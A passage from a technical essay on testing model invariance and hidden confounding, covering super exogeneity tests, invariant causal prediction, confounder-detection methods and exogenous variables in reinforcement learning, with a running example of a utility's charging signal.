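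In US data from 1960 to 2005, ordinary Chow tests with an unknown break date found no break in the equations for output, inflation or interest rates. Tests that allowed for changing noise found a break in all three. The estimated dates are 1980 for the interest rate rule, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. We would expect this order if the Federal Reserve's new policy changed the other two relations, but other changes in the early 1980s could also have produced it.

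These results greatly weaken the case against the critique, because many of the studies used to argue against it relied on super exogeneity tests. If such a test has a power of 9%, ten independent studies of relations that do depend on policy will all pass about 39% of the time. Discounting badly specified models, as the meta-analysis did, does not solve this problem, because a well-specified model can still be estimated on too little data.

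### An automatic test

One way to increase power is to make better use of the breaks that occurred. Many earlier tests required the investigator to know or guess when the input's process had changed. Hendry and Santos designed a test that a computer can run without this information.

1. Model the input using its own past values and those of the other variables.
2. For every date in the sample, create an impulse indicator, a variable that equals 1 on that date and 0 on all others. A regression cannot estimate as many coefficients as there are observations, so add half of the indicators to the model and note which are significant. Do the same with the other half, then combine the significant ones.
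3. Add these indicators to the conditional model and test whether they are jointly significant there.

The indicators that remain after the second step mark the dates on which the input moved in a way its own model cannot explain. If the input is super exogenous, these dates are not special in the conditional model. Otherwise, the conditional model's intercept shifts by (β − γ) times the shift in the input's mean, and the indicators detect this shift.

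Testing hundreds of indicators produces false alarms mainly in the second step, where they do little harm. With 100 observations and a 1% significance level, about one indicator is retained by chance, and it will be significant in the conditional model no more often than any other irrelevant variable. In simulations with more than 100 observations, the test wrongly rejected super exogeneity about as often as its significance level implies, even when the input's mean jumped from 1 to 101. With 50 observations and a 1% level in the second step, about half of all samples yielded no indicators, so super exogeneity passed by default.

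Hendry and Santos also simulated failures of super exogeneity. The slope γ of the conditional model was 2, while the structural parameter β was either 1 (a large violation) or 1.75 (a small one). The input's mean shifted for the last 20 of 100 observations. The table compares the power of the automatic test with that of a test for which the investigator knows exactly when the shift occurred. The significance level is 2.5%, and shifts are measured in standard deviations of the input.

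| Shift in the input | β = 1, automatic | β = 1, known dates | β = 1.75, automatic | β = 1.75, known dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 99% | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 3% | 25% |
| 3 | 72% | 100% | 11% | 38% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 42% | 43% |

Knowing the dates helps a great deal when the shifts are small. A historian of the British economy may have to search for them, but a utility that changes its own signalling policy knows the date and should use it. The small violation is hard to detect even when the dates are known. More data help. With 300 observations, 50 of them after the shift, the automatic test at the 5% level detected the large violation 94% of the time for a shift of two standard deviations.

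### Changes that leave the average alone

Hendry and Santos designed their test for shifts in the mean because other changes are surprisingly difficult to detect. Suppose a utility sets tonight's discount at 1 cent plus 0.8 times last night's discount, plus noise. In the long run the discount averages 5 cents, since 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. The utility then switches to 4 cents plus 0.2 times last night's discount. Both numbers in the rule are very different, but the average is still 5. Someone who continues to forecast with the old rule makes an average error of

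(4 + 0.2x) − (1 + 0.8x) = −0.6 × (x − 5),

where x is last night's discount. The errors are positive on some nights and negative on others, and they average zero. If the utility had instead changed only the intercept, from 1 to 2, the forecasts would be too low by 1 cent every night on average, and the long-run average would rise to 10. This is much easier to notice.

Hendry and Santos demonstrated this with two variables that affect each other over time. After 75 of 100 observations, they changed every coefficient by 10 to 40 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the intercepts by even more, but kept both long-run means the same. A Chow test at the 1% level rejected stability less than 13% of the time. When they left the coefficients alone and shifted the intercepts by only five standard deviations of the noise, the test rejected stability almost every time, even if the shift lasted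 a single period. The results were similar for the conditional model of one variable given the other.

This is a serious limitation if a specification concerns more than averages. The risk of an overload could stay at 11% each evening while two overloads in a row became much more likely. A test good at detecting shifts in the mean would probably miss this change. Hendry and Santos recommend re-estimating the model on a fairly short stretch of recent data, which can reveal such a change once enough observations have accumulated, if nothing else has changed since.

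### UK money demand revisited

Hendry and Santos applied their test to the standard case, the demand for M1 in the UK, using quarterly data from 1964 to 1989. M1 is a measure of money that includes cash and current accounts. The inputs were total spending, inflation and the interest that people give up by holding money. Britain went through several shocks in that period, including decimalisation, the introduction of value added tax and an oil crisis.

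With a 1% significance level for the impulse indicators, the test found ten unusual dates in the three inputs. The ten indicators were not jointly significant in the money demand equation, so the test did not reject super exogeneity. With a 2.5% level, 37 indicators survived and the test narrowly rejected super exogeneity at the 5% level. Hendry and Santos think this may be partly because so many indicators leave few degrees of freedom in a sample of about a hundred quarters. They also searched for unusual dates in the money demand equation itself. They found five, but only the second quarter of 1973, when value added tax was introduced, was also unusual for the inputs. They conclude that there is minimal evidence against super exogeneity. That is a fair reading, but the result depends on a threshold that the investigator chooses.

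If people's demand for money was invariant, they cannot have been forecasting with the processes that generated spending, inflation and interest rates, because those processes changed. But they may still have been looking ahead. Hendry and Santos suggest that people expected next quarter's values to be the same as this quarter's. This is a sensible way to forecast when breaks are frequent and unpredictable, and it does not involve any policy parameters. The conditional model would then be invariant for as long as people kept forecasting this way. They might stop if policy became predictable enough for another method to work better.

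The data end in 1989 because several large building societies then became banks and their deposits began to count as M1, which changed what M1 measured. No test on the earlier data could have shown whether the equation would still hold after this change.

Evidence from later periods is mixed. *On the empirical relevance of the Lucas critique* finds that the critique does not apply to money demand in the euro area during quantitative easing, when the central bank bought bonds on a large scale. But super exogeneity fails for American money demand from 1990 to 2015, a period that includes the Federal Reserve's response to the financial crisis.

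### Invariant causal prediction

Econometricians test whether a particular relation is invariant. In 2016, the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this around and used invariance to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments, such as different places, periods or experimental conditions. It starts from the idea that an outcome should depend on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, provided that nothing interferes with the outcome's own mechanism. The method has three steps:

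1. For every subset of the recorded variables, including the empty one, test whether the outcome has the same distribution given those variables in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

If the tests use a 5% level, the probability that every variable in the output is a direct cause of the outcome is at least 95%. This is because the set of all direct causes is invariant by assumption, so it passes with at least that probability. When it passes, the output contains only direct causes. The invariance assumption requires that no environment changes the outcome's own mechanism and that no hidden variable confounds the outcome with its direct causes.

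Suppose a utility has logs from two crews of operators. The careful crew follows the old operators' rule and mostly holds the charging signal back where cars charge automatically. The other crew tosses coins. The logs record the signal X, the neighbourhood type U and overloads Y. With enough data, the tests give these results:

| Subset | Overload risk compared | Careful crew | Coin tosses | Result |
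|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All evenings | 4.9% | 7% | Rejected |
| X | With the signal | 5.6% | 11% | Rejected |
| U | Automatic neighbourhoods | 8% | 12.5% | Rejected |
| X and U | Automatic neighbourhoods with the signal | 20% | 20% | Passed |

The output is X and U, which is correct because both are direct causes of overloads in a graph without the load. If the logs had not recorded U, no subset would have passed, and the utility would have known that some assumption was wrong, but only because the crews used different rules. If both crews had been careful in the same way, every subset would have passed, including the empty one, so the output would have been empty.

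The logs could also include the transformer's load, M. An overload occurs on 40% of evenings with a high load whichever crew is on duty, so M alone is also invariant. X and U together still pass the test, and since the two subsets have no variable in common, the output is empty. A third environment, in which home batteries supply part of the evening demand in some neighbourhoods, can resolve this. High loads become rarer for every combination of signal and neighbourhood type, so X and U together fail the test. Every subset that passes then contains M, and the output is M. More variables therefore require more varied environments. They also require more tests, since the number of subsets doubles with each variable and 20 variables have about a million.

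A super exogeneity test with little power will fail to reject a relation that depends on policy. When invariant causal prediction has little power because there is too little data, more subsets pass. This can only shrink the output, so the method will return few variables or none, and its guarantee holds however weak the tests are.

But this guarantee is about which variables belong in a model, and a modeller who wants to leave one out needs a guarantee that it does not belong. A variable may be missing from the output because it is not a cause, because the environments were too similar or because the sample was too small. In the example with only two crews and the load in the logs, the output contains none of the three variables, and a modeller who therefore dropped them all would have nothing left to predict overloads with. The modeller could instead rely on a particular subset that passed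 the test, such as M, and omit the rest, which is also how one would justify a stable blanket from data. But this justification again rests on a test that failed to reject invariance, so the same concerns about power apply.

### A passed test for the charging signal

Suppose a utility sent the signal on a random 10% of evenings and later on a random 20%. It has records of 400 evenings with a signal from each period, and the overload rate on those evenings was 11% in both. The utility changed how often it sent the signal, but the risk of an overload on evenings with a signal stayed the same, so super exogeneity passes the test.

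If the evenings are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in risk runs from −4.3 to +4.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true increase of four points. If the safety specification allows a risk of at most 12%, passing the test does not show that the more frequent signals are safe. Ruling out an increase of more than one point would take about 7,500 evenings with a signal in each period, and more if neighbourhoods appear repeatedly, because overloads in the same neighbourhood are not independent. A verifier should use the interval, since either sample could pass the test.

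A larger sample would not justify going far beyond 20% either. As Hendry and Santos note, every claim of super exogeneity is limited to a class of interventions, and the utility has tested only one intervention, a change from 10% to 20% of evenings. Owners may not bother to change their settings for a discount that comes once or twice a week, but may well do so for one that comes every night. The records do not cover an AI system that sends the signal on 90% of evenings.

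## Testing for hidden common causes, 1990 to 2026

Super exogeneity tests and invariant causal prediction both need records from periods or places that differ. The old operators' logs were recorded under a single policy and contain only the signal X and the overload Y. From these logs alone, no test can show whether a hidden variable influenced both.

### Two variables

Any joint distribution of X and Y can arise without a hidden common cause. Drawing X from P(x) and then Y from P(y | x) produces it, with X as a cause of Y. The same distribution can also come from a hidden common cause alone. Let U be a card with a value for X and a value for Y written on it, drawn with probability P(x, y), and let X and Y take their values from the card. X then has no effect on Y, but their joint distribution is the same.

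The logs do set limits on the risk. For each evening, let Y(1) be the outcome that would occur if someone sent the signal. On evenings when the operators sent it, Y(1) is the recorded outcome. On the other evenings, nobody knows Y(1). Therefore

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y(1) = 1).

The first term on the right is 0.5 × 0.056 = 0.028. The second is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and P(X = 0) = 0.5. So the risk under do(X = 1) is between 2.8% and 52.8%. More data would not narrow this interval, because the logs would be identical whether none or all of the evenings without a signal would have had an overload if there had been a signal.

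Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. The same calculation for evenings without the signal gives 2.1% to 52.1%, so the signal could do anything from lowering the risk by 49.3 percentage points to raising it by 50.7. For a yes-or-no outcome, the interval for the effect is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

But a safety proof needs only an upper limit on the risk with the signal, and the interval for that risk is as wide as P(X = 0), the share of evenings without the signal. If the operators had sent the signal on 98% of evenings, with the same overload rate of 5.6% on those evenings, the interval would run from 5.5% to 7.5%. A verifier with a limit of 8% could approve the signal for similar evenings without assuming anything about confounding.

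### Independence patterns

Further variables can expose a hidden cause, as the coin-toss signals did for the overloads on two evenings. The general pattern is

Z1 → X ↔ Y ← Z2,

where the double-headed arrow again stands for the hidden cause. Z1 is independent of Y, so X does not cause Y, and Z2 is independent of X, so Y does not cause X.

### Verma constraints

Some graphs with hidden variables restrict the data in ways that no independence test can detect. Verma and Pearl published an example in 1990, and the case of the inspector's list has the same structure. Suppose that two inspectors compile the list of risky neighbourhoods, that chance decides who visits which neighbourhood, and that the operators look only at the list. The graph is

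inspector → list → signal → overload, with list ← U → overload.

One inspector classifies 75% of each type of neighbourhood correctly and the other 95%. For the less accurate inspector, the overload risk with the signal is 6.5% for neighbourhoods off the list and 15.5% for those on it. For the more accurate one, the risks are 2.9% and 19.1%. Knowing which inspector classified a neighbourhood therefore helps predict overloads even when the list and the signal are known, and no other choice of conditioning variables makes the inspector and overloads independent.

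But if one adjusts for the list separately for each inspector, both calculations give 11%. In general, the sum

Σ P(y | x, list, inspector) × P(list | inspector)

over the values of the list is the same for every inspector. Because the operators look only at the list, the signal carries no further information about U once the list and the inspector are known. Each term is therefore equal to Σ P(u) P(list | u, inspector) P(y | x, u), summed over u. Adding up over the list removes the middle factor, and with it the inspector.

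If the operators also drive past and send the signal half as often as before where they see many charging points, U becomes a hidden common cause of signals and overloads. The adjusted risk is then 8.7% for the less accurate inspector and 10.4% for the other, and this difference shows that the graph is wrong. If both inspectors had been 75% accurate, both figures would have been 8.7%, so the constraint would have held even though the risk was still wrong.

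### The instrumental inequality

Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, give three requirements for an instrument. It must influence the action, affect the outcome only through the action, and share no hidden causes with the outcome. Suppose that a coin decides each evening whether a manager recommends the signal to the operators (Z = 1) or stays silent (Z = 0). The graph is

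Z → X → Y, with X ← U → Y.

Pearl derived a test for instruments in 1995. Let Y(x) be the outcome that would occur if someone set X to x. Evenings with X = x and Y = y are a subset of the evenings with Y(x) = y, so P(X = x, Y = y | z) is at most P(Y(x) = y). This limit is the same for both values of z if the instrument is valid. The probabilities P(Y(x) = y) add up to 1 over all y, so for every x,

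Σ max P(X = x, Y = y | z) ≤ 1,

where the sum is over y and the maximum over z. If the data violate this inequality, Z is not a valid instrument. The inequality can reveal a hidden common cause of Z and Y, but it allows for one between X and Y.

The test is weak. Suppose the operators follow their old rule when the manager is silent. When she recommends the signal, they always send it where owners decide and send it on 90% of evenings where cars charge automatically. P(X = 1, Y = 0 | Z = 0) is then 0.5 × 0.944 = 0.472. With a recommendation, they send the signal on 95% of evenings, so the inequality for X = 1 fails only if more than 55.6% of those signals are followed by an overload. The test would therefore not detect it if the recommendation doubled the overload risk by some route other than the signal.

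The instrument is more useful for narrowing the bounds. On evenings with a recommendation, P(X = 1, Y = 1) is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.20 = 10%, and only 5% of those evenings lack a signal. The risk under do(X = 1) is therefore between 10% and 15%, so a verifier with a limit of 8% can reject the signal without data on U.

### Refuting and confirming

Each of these patterns can refute the assumption that there is no hidden cause at a particular place in the graph, but none can confirm it, because the card construction works for any number of variables. If each card contains a complete row of the data and every variable copies its entry from the card, the card is a hidden common cause that reproduces the whole data set, including every independence and Verma constraint.

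*Finding Latent Causes in Causal Networks* (2008) calls causal sufficiency untestable in practice and often violated. "Untestable" is slightly too pessimistic, since data can sometimes refute causal sufficiency. Such a refutation usually depends on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph.

### Which parts of faithfulness are testable?

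The argument about Z1 and Z2 relied on faithfulness to get from an independence to a missing arrow. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, point out that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any pattern of independence. Someone who rejects faithfulness can therefore always explain the data without a hidden cause, by supposing that some effects cancel exactly.

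Zhang and Spirtes split faithfulness into parts and show that some of them are testable. In their example, birth control pills raise the level of a blood-clotting chemical but prevent pregnancy, and both the chemical and pregnancy can cause thrombosis. If the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel exactly, the pill is independent of thrombosis. It is also independent of thrombosis given both the chemical and pregnancy, but not given only one of them.

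No graph can be faithful to this pattern. If pregnancy is a collider on the path from the pill through pregnancy to thrombosis, no set that separates the pill from thrombosis can contain pregnancy. If it is not a collider, every such set must contain it. Here one separating set is empty and the other contains pregnancy, so an analyst can tell that faithfulness has failed.

Cancellation is undetectable if one of the two routes is a direct arrow. Averin and colleagues give equations for such a case. For example, suppose that each signal adds 10 kilowatts of car charging, and that home batteries respond to the same signal by supplying 10 kilowatts. The signal is then independent of the transformer's load, but dependent on it given the amount of car charging. The graph

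signal → car charging ← load

is faithful to these data, although it is wrong. An analyst who uses it will predict correctly that signals do not change the load, until the batteries are empty one evening.

Zhang and Spirtes show that, instead of full faithfulness, one need only assume that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whatever else one conditions on. The rest of faithfulness is then either testable or irrelevant to causal inference. They add that even this weaker condition is stronger than reliable causal inference requires. Meek's proof that exact cancellation has probability zero gives little reason to rule it out in the battery example, because the proof assumes randomly drawn probabilities and the utility installed the batteries to keep the load steady.

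### How much data is enough?

Near-cancellation can make an effect hard to detect even when faithfulness holds, as with the two nearly fair coins. Suppose the operators had been slightly more careful and sent the signal with probability 0.86 where owners decide and 0.14 elsewhere. The logged overload risk would have been 4.52% with the signal and 4.44% without it. The true effect is still 8 percentage points, but an analyst would need about a million evenings with the signal and a million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting any association. The association vanishes at a probability of 19/22, or about 0.864, and faithfulness rules out only that exact value, not the values close to it.

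James Robins, Richard Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Larry Wasserman proved in *Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003) that when hidden common causes are possible, assuming faithfulness allows pointwise consistent tests for causal effects but no uniformly consistent ones. A test is pointwise consistent if, for every possible distribution, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size can keep that probability small for all distributions. An analyst who assumes only faithfulness therefore can't calculate how many observations would be enough to keep the probability of error small.

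*Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, 2025) describes a related problem in the FCI algorithm, which deletes an edge if any one of many tests finds the two variables it connects independent. If each test has a 99% chance of detecting a real dependence and the tests err independently, a real edge will survive 100 tests only 37% of the time. One of the paper's alternatives, LV-Dumb, first learns a graph without hidden variables and then marks which arrows a hidden cause might explain. It cannot establish that a hidden common cause exists, but in their simulations it often matches or exceeds the accuracy of more complex algorithms. This suggests that tests designed to find hidden causes often add little accuracy in practice.

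### Conditional independence tests without power

Independence tests have a more basic limit, unrelated to causation. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, consider tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. They prove that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every distribution with this independence, it also detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

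Conditional independence is hard to test when the variable being conditioned on is continuous, because such a variable can contain an unlimited amount of information. Suppose that X and Y are dependent given the temperature. In another possible world, the temperature's distant decimal places encode the value of X. The exact temperature then determines X, so Y gives no further information about X and the two are independent given the temperature. A test would need to detect every possible code to tell the two worlds apart.

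The theorem does not apply if Z has only a few values, because one can then test for independence within each value. It therefore poses no difficulty for the charging logs when they record U as yes or no. But the theorem does apply when one compares outcome distributions in two environments given a continuous predictor. Invariant causal prediction makes this comparison if, for example, the logs record the load in kilowatts.

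Shah and Peters propose a practical test, the generalised covariance measure. It regresses X and Y separately on Z, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. The false alarm rate approaches the chosen level if the product of the regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. This condition is plausible if X and Y depend smoothly on Z, but an analyst has to assume it. The test also misses dependences that leave the errors uncorrelated.

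### Comparing a trial with the logs

Researchers can test observational data for confounding by comparing it with a randomised trial. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, estimate the effect of an action from each source and test whether the two estimates differ. They resample both data sets many times, calculate the difference each time, and reject the hypothesis of no confounding if the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero. In simulations with 100 trial participants and 2,000 observational cases, the test wrongly rejected this hypothesis between 5.0% and 5.3% of the time at the 5% level.

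They also used data from Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They used 200 pupils as the trial sample and built a confounded observational data set from the rest. In urban and suburban schools, they kept all pupils from regular classes but only the better-scoring half from small ones. In rural and inner-city schools, they kept all pupils from small classes but only the lower-scoring half from regular ones. With school location hidden, the estimated benefit of small classes was 24.65 points in the trial and 41.39 in the observational data, and the test rejected. With location recorded, the estimates were 25.38 and 29.64, and the test did not reject.

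Liu and Xie count both results as successes, but the second is doubtful. They selected pupils by their test scores, so the comparison favours small classes even within each type of school, and recording the location does not remove this bias. If the selection worked as they describe, the test should have rejected both times. It probably failed to do so because the trial was small.

Liu and Xie also find that, in a linear model, the test's power does not depend on how strongly the confounder affects the outcome. This holds only if the other influences on the outcome change in proportion, which amounts to a change of units. If the confounder's effect alone shrinks towards zero, so does the test's ability to detect it.

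For the charging signal, the trial would show an effect of 8 percentage points and the logs would show 1.4. With plenty of logs, a trial of about 230 evenings with the signal and 230 without would detect the difference between the two estimates four times out of five.

In place of no confounding, the test assumes that the action has the same effect in both samples. This is often doubtful, since people who volunteer for charging trials differ from a utility's other customers. A rejection may therefore reflect a difference between the two groups rather than confounding, and the two estimates may agree because such a difference offsets the confounding.

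### Two regressions on one data set

In *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) look for confounding without a trial or a second environment. They fit the outcome as a flexible function of the action and the recorded covariates, then refit it with more weight on cases where these inputs are large. If the function has the right form and the noise is independent of the inputs, both fits approach the same coefficients. Chen and colleagues treat a significant difference as evidence of a hidden confounder.

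They tested the method on records of twin births, using real covariates but simulated actions and outcomes. For each strength of confounding, they generated 30 data sets of 1,000 cases each. The method raised no false alarms when there was no confounding, though with so few data sets the true rate could be as high as about 10%. It detected confounding in more than 95% of data sets at a strength of 1 or above, but at 0.25 it distinguished confounded from unconfounded data no better than chance.

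Chen and colleagues claim that, with unlimited data, the two fits agree if and only if there is no hidden confounder. This cannot be true in general. A sufficiently flexible regression approaches the average outcome for each combination of inputs, whatever positive weights it uses, so both fits agree even if a confounder has distorted those averages. In the charging logs, for example, the fit consists of two overload rates, 5.6% and 4.2%, and giving more weight to all evenings with a signal changes neither.

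The method can therefore detect a confounder only if the fitted function is flexible enough to follow the true effect but too rigid to follow the distortion. The method assumes this instead of assuming that there is no confounding, and nobody can check the assumption without knowing the true effect. If the function is too rigid to follow the true effect, the fits can differ even without a confounder. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, an older method that assumes linear relations often produced false detections of confounding because the true relations were curved.

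### Recovering hidden types

Mixture methods assume a hidden confounder exists and try to reconstruct it. Sood and Shah survey methods that treat the data as a mixture of a few hidden types. Given estimates of how common each type is and how its outcomes respond to the action, the adjustment formula gives the effect of an intervention.

This is impossible with a single evening per neighbourhood. A model with two types has seven unknown probabilities: one for the share of automatic neighbourhoods, two for the operators' rule and four for the overload risks. The distribution of X and Y has only three independent probabilities. With 50 evenings of records for each neighbourhood, however, the old operators will have sent about 40 signals where owners decide and about 10 where cars charge automatically, usually within about three of those numbers. An analyst can sort the neighbourhoods by this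 count, recover U almost perfectly and calculate the correct risk of 11%.

This method assumes that every hidden confounder is a fixed trait with a known number of types, and that the types differ enough for the data to separate them. If the operators had also held back on hot evenings, the weather would have been a confounder that changed from evening to evening, and sorting neighbourhoods would not have removed it. Sood and Shah say that developing methods to check such conditions from data is an important open direction.

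### Asking the people who decided

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, start from a result that contradicts medical knowledge. In three intensive-care databases, after they adjusted for recorded variables such as age, sex and severity of illness, mechanical ventilation seemed to increase deaths among the patients who received it. They say experts would strongly reject this conclusion, since doctors usually ventilate patients for a good reason, and they regard the result as a near-certain sign of hidden confounding.

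Plečko and colleagues propose asking doctors to identify the confounder, because a hidden variable can influence a treatment decision only if the person deciding has some information about it. Few doctors could list every unrecorded cause of ventilation and death from memory, so the researchers would show them two patients with the same records, only one of whom was ventilated, and ask why. A doctor might answer that the ventilated patient was visibly struggling to breathe.

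If exact matches are scarce, the researcher can pair patients whose records imply the same probability of treatment, or pair an untreated patient with a treated one who looks healthier on every recorded measure. Plečko and colleagues prove that the treated patient in such a pair tends to have higher values of the hidden variables. For exact matches, this result requires that higher values never make treatment less likely and that multiple hidden variables tend to rise together. For pairs in which the treated patient looks healthier, it requires further conditions, which may fail if the recorded and hidden variables are strongly correlated.

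The charging operators would probably have mentioned the charging points if someone had shown them two such neighbourhoods. The interviews are therefore a good way to find variables to measure, but they depend on people knowing and reporting their reasons, so a new variable may exist even if nobody names one.

### Randomisation

If a coin decides whether to send the signal, nobody needs to test for a hidden common cause of signals and overloads. The coin has no causes in common with overloads, so evenings with and without the signal differ only by chance in everything that came before. The unknown term in the bounds becomes P(X = 0) × P(Y = 1 | X = 1), and the risk is

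0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 11%.

As Liu and Xie note, the required independence holds by design. The card construction no longer works, because the analyst knows that X came from a coin, not a card. Whoever runs an AI system can randomize its outputs in the same way.

The probability of sending the signal can also vary. A utility could send it on 90% of cool evenings and 30% of hot ones, provided that its rule uses only recorded variables and chance, and the analyst then adjusts for the weather. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable if the distribution of X given Z is known. The utility knows this distribution because it wrote the rule. It still has to check that the system followed the rule, which it can do by comparing the signals sent with the random draws.

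Randomisation removes confounding only for the variable that is randomised. If the signals are sent at random, the estimated effect of the signal on overloads is unconfounded, but the estimated effect of the load is still confounded, because hot weather both raises the load and slows the transformer's cooling.

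## Leaving out what an agent cannot influence, 2018 to 2026

Hot weather affects the transformer, but no charging signal affects the weather. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, have studied what a model can leave out when influence runs only one way. They usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards often counting for less. "Markov" means the current state and action contain everything from the past that helps predict the next state.

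### A state that predicts its own future

A modeller who drops a variable merges all states that differ only in that variable. The smaller model is still a Markov process if, for every action, all states in a merged group have the same probability of moving to any given group. Probabilists call this condition lumpability. If the states in a group also yield the same rewards, computer scientists call them bisimilar. A Markov blanket for a single prediction does not guarantee lumpability, because the reduced state must also predict its own next value.

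The charging model without U (whether most cars in a neighbourhood charge automatically on the signal) violates the condition, and its relative error grows with the number of evenings. For two overloads in a row, it gave 1.2% when the true probability was 2.0%. For three, with a signal every evening and unchanged habits, the true probability is

0.5 × 0.02³ + 0.5 × 0.20³ = 0.40%,

while a model that in effect redraws U each evening gives 0.11³ = 0.13%.

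The modeller could repair the model without recording U by adding to the state the number of evenings the neighbourhood has had the signal and the number of those evenings that ended in an overload. These counts determine the probability that U = 1, and so the risk on the next evening. But calculating that probability requires the separate overload risks of 2% and 20%, which only someone who already knows about U would have.

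Although the signals have no influence on U in this calculation, leaving U out makes the forecast wrong by a factor of three. So a variable can be unsafe to omit even when the agent cannot control it.

### Splitting the reward

In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) worked out what one can remove from a model. They were interested in mobile phone networks, where an operator adjusts settings to reduce the number of users with slow connections. That number depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, which makes it hard to learn what the settings do.

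Let w be the part of the state that the agent cannot influence and e the rest. Dietterich and colleagues call w exogenous if

P(e′, w′ | e, w, a) = P(w′ | w) × P(e′ | e, w, a).

Neither a nor e appears in the first factor, so the agent's actions cannot affect w, even indirectly. As with strong exogeneity, there is no feedback, and one can forecast w from its own history. The reward is also assumed to be a sum, r_exo(w) + r_end(e, w, a), whose first term depends only on w.

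For example, suppose air conditioning overloads the transformer on 10% of hot afternoons and 1% of cool ones, whatever signals the system sends, and these overloads do not affect the evening. If the reward subtracts a fixed penalty for each overload, the penalty for afternoon overloads belongs to r_exo and the penalty for evening overloads belongs to r_end.

The Bellman equation states that the value with h steps left is the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the expected value with h − 1 steps left, multiplied by a discount factor γ. Dietterich and colleagues prove that under their two assumptions it splits into

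V(e, w; h) = V_exo(w; h) + V_end(e, w; h), where

V_exo(w; h) = r_exo(w) + γ E[V_exo(w′; h − 1)] and

V_end(e, w; h) = max over a of { r_end(e, w, a) + γ E[V_end(e′, w′; h − 1)] }.

The rewards here are averages. The proof is by induction. If the value splits into V_exo and V_end with h − 1 steps left, then every term in V_exo is the same for all actions, so V_exo can move outside the maximum, leaving V_end inside. Any policy that is best for the reduced problem, with r_end as its only reward, is therefore also best for the full one.

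The theorem removes a reward, but w has to stay in the second equation because the weather may determine how dangerous a signal is.

Removing the exogenous reward r_exo usually speeds up learning by reducing noise, but not always. Dietterich and colleagues use a standard bound on the number of trial runs needed to estimate a policy's value. They show that removing r_exo lowers this bound only if the variance of the exogenous return is greater than −2 times its covariance with the endogenous return. If the two returns offset each other strongly enough, their sum varies less than the endogenous return alone, so removing r_exo increases the noise.

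### Finding the exogenous part

If the modeller does not know which variables are exogenous, an algorithm can search for them in recorded transitions. Dietterich and colleagues look for the largest set of linear combinations of the state variables whose next values, given their current ones, are nearly independent of the action and the rest of the state. They measure dependence by partial correlation and accept a set if the correlation is below 0.05. One version of the algorithm tries every number of combinations, starting with the largest, and a faster version adds one combination at a time. A regression then predicts the reward from the exogenous part of the state, and the agent learns from the part of the reward that the regression does not predict.

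They tested this on a simulator built from five days of hourly data from a mobile network with 105 cells. The agent set the signal strength at which a phone could switch to another frequency band. With the reduced reward, learning converged after 165 steps. With the full reward, the agent had achieved 73% of that improvement by step 165 and needed another 90 steps for the rest. In an artificial problem with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables, agents using either version of the algorithm also learned much faster than an agent with the full reward.

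Another experiment was meant to make the method fail. The state had two parts,

w′ = 0.9w + noise and e′ = 0.9e + a + 0.1w + noise,

with rewards that offset each other. Learning was indeed slower when the researchers gave the agent the true split. But the agents that used the algorithms' own splits kept up with the full problem, and Dietterich and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had discovered further exogenous state. By the equations, however, any combination that includes e depends on the action. If the algorithms accepted such a combination, it was exogenous only to within their tolerance. This did no harm to learning, but it would matter in a proof that relied on the absence of influence.

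### What to keep and what to drop

Some exogenous variables can be dropped altogether. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, give the example of a robot that walks past a pond. Its camera records ducks, ripples and changing light, none of which affects where the robot goes or what it is trying to do. They call this an exogenous block process and require that

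P(e′, w′ | e, w, a) = P(w′ | w) × P(e′ | e, a).

This definition differs from the one by Dietterich and colleagues only in omitting w from the last factor, and that omission allows a modeller to leave the ducks out of the model. "Block" refers to a further assumption, that each camera image is compatible with only one combination of e and w.

*Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, 2024) considers variables that the agent does influence. For example, a boat makes ripples, but the ripples affect neither its steering nor its reward. The ripples are needed to predict the complete next state, but not to choose the best action. So whether a variable can be left out depends on what it affects. If it stays in the model, how it has to be modeled depends on whether the agent influences it.

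| | Affects the reward or the rest of the state | Affects neither |
|---|---|---|
| Actions influence it | Charging habits, after months of signals: keep, and model the response | A boat's ripples: drop |
| Actions do not influence it | The weather: keep, and learn it from old records | Ducks on a pond: drop |

Whether a variable can be left out depends on the reward. The ripples are irrelevant to a boat rewarded for arriving on time, but they matter to someone in a canoe nearby. If a safety specification mentions the canoe, the model must include the ripples, even though the boat's best policy for its own reward does not depend on them.

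### Learning from old records

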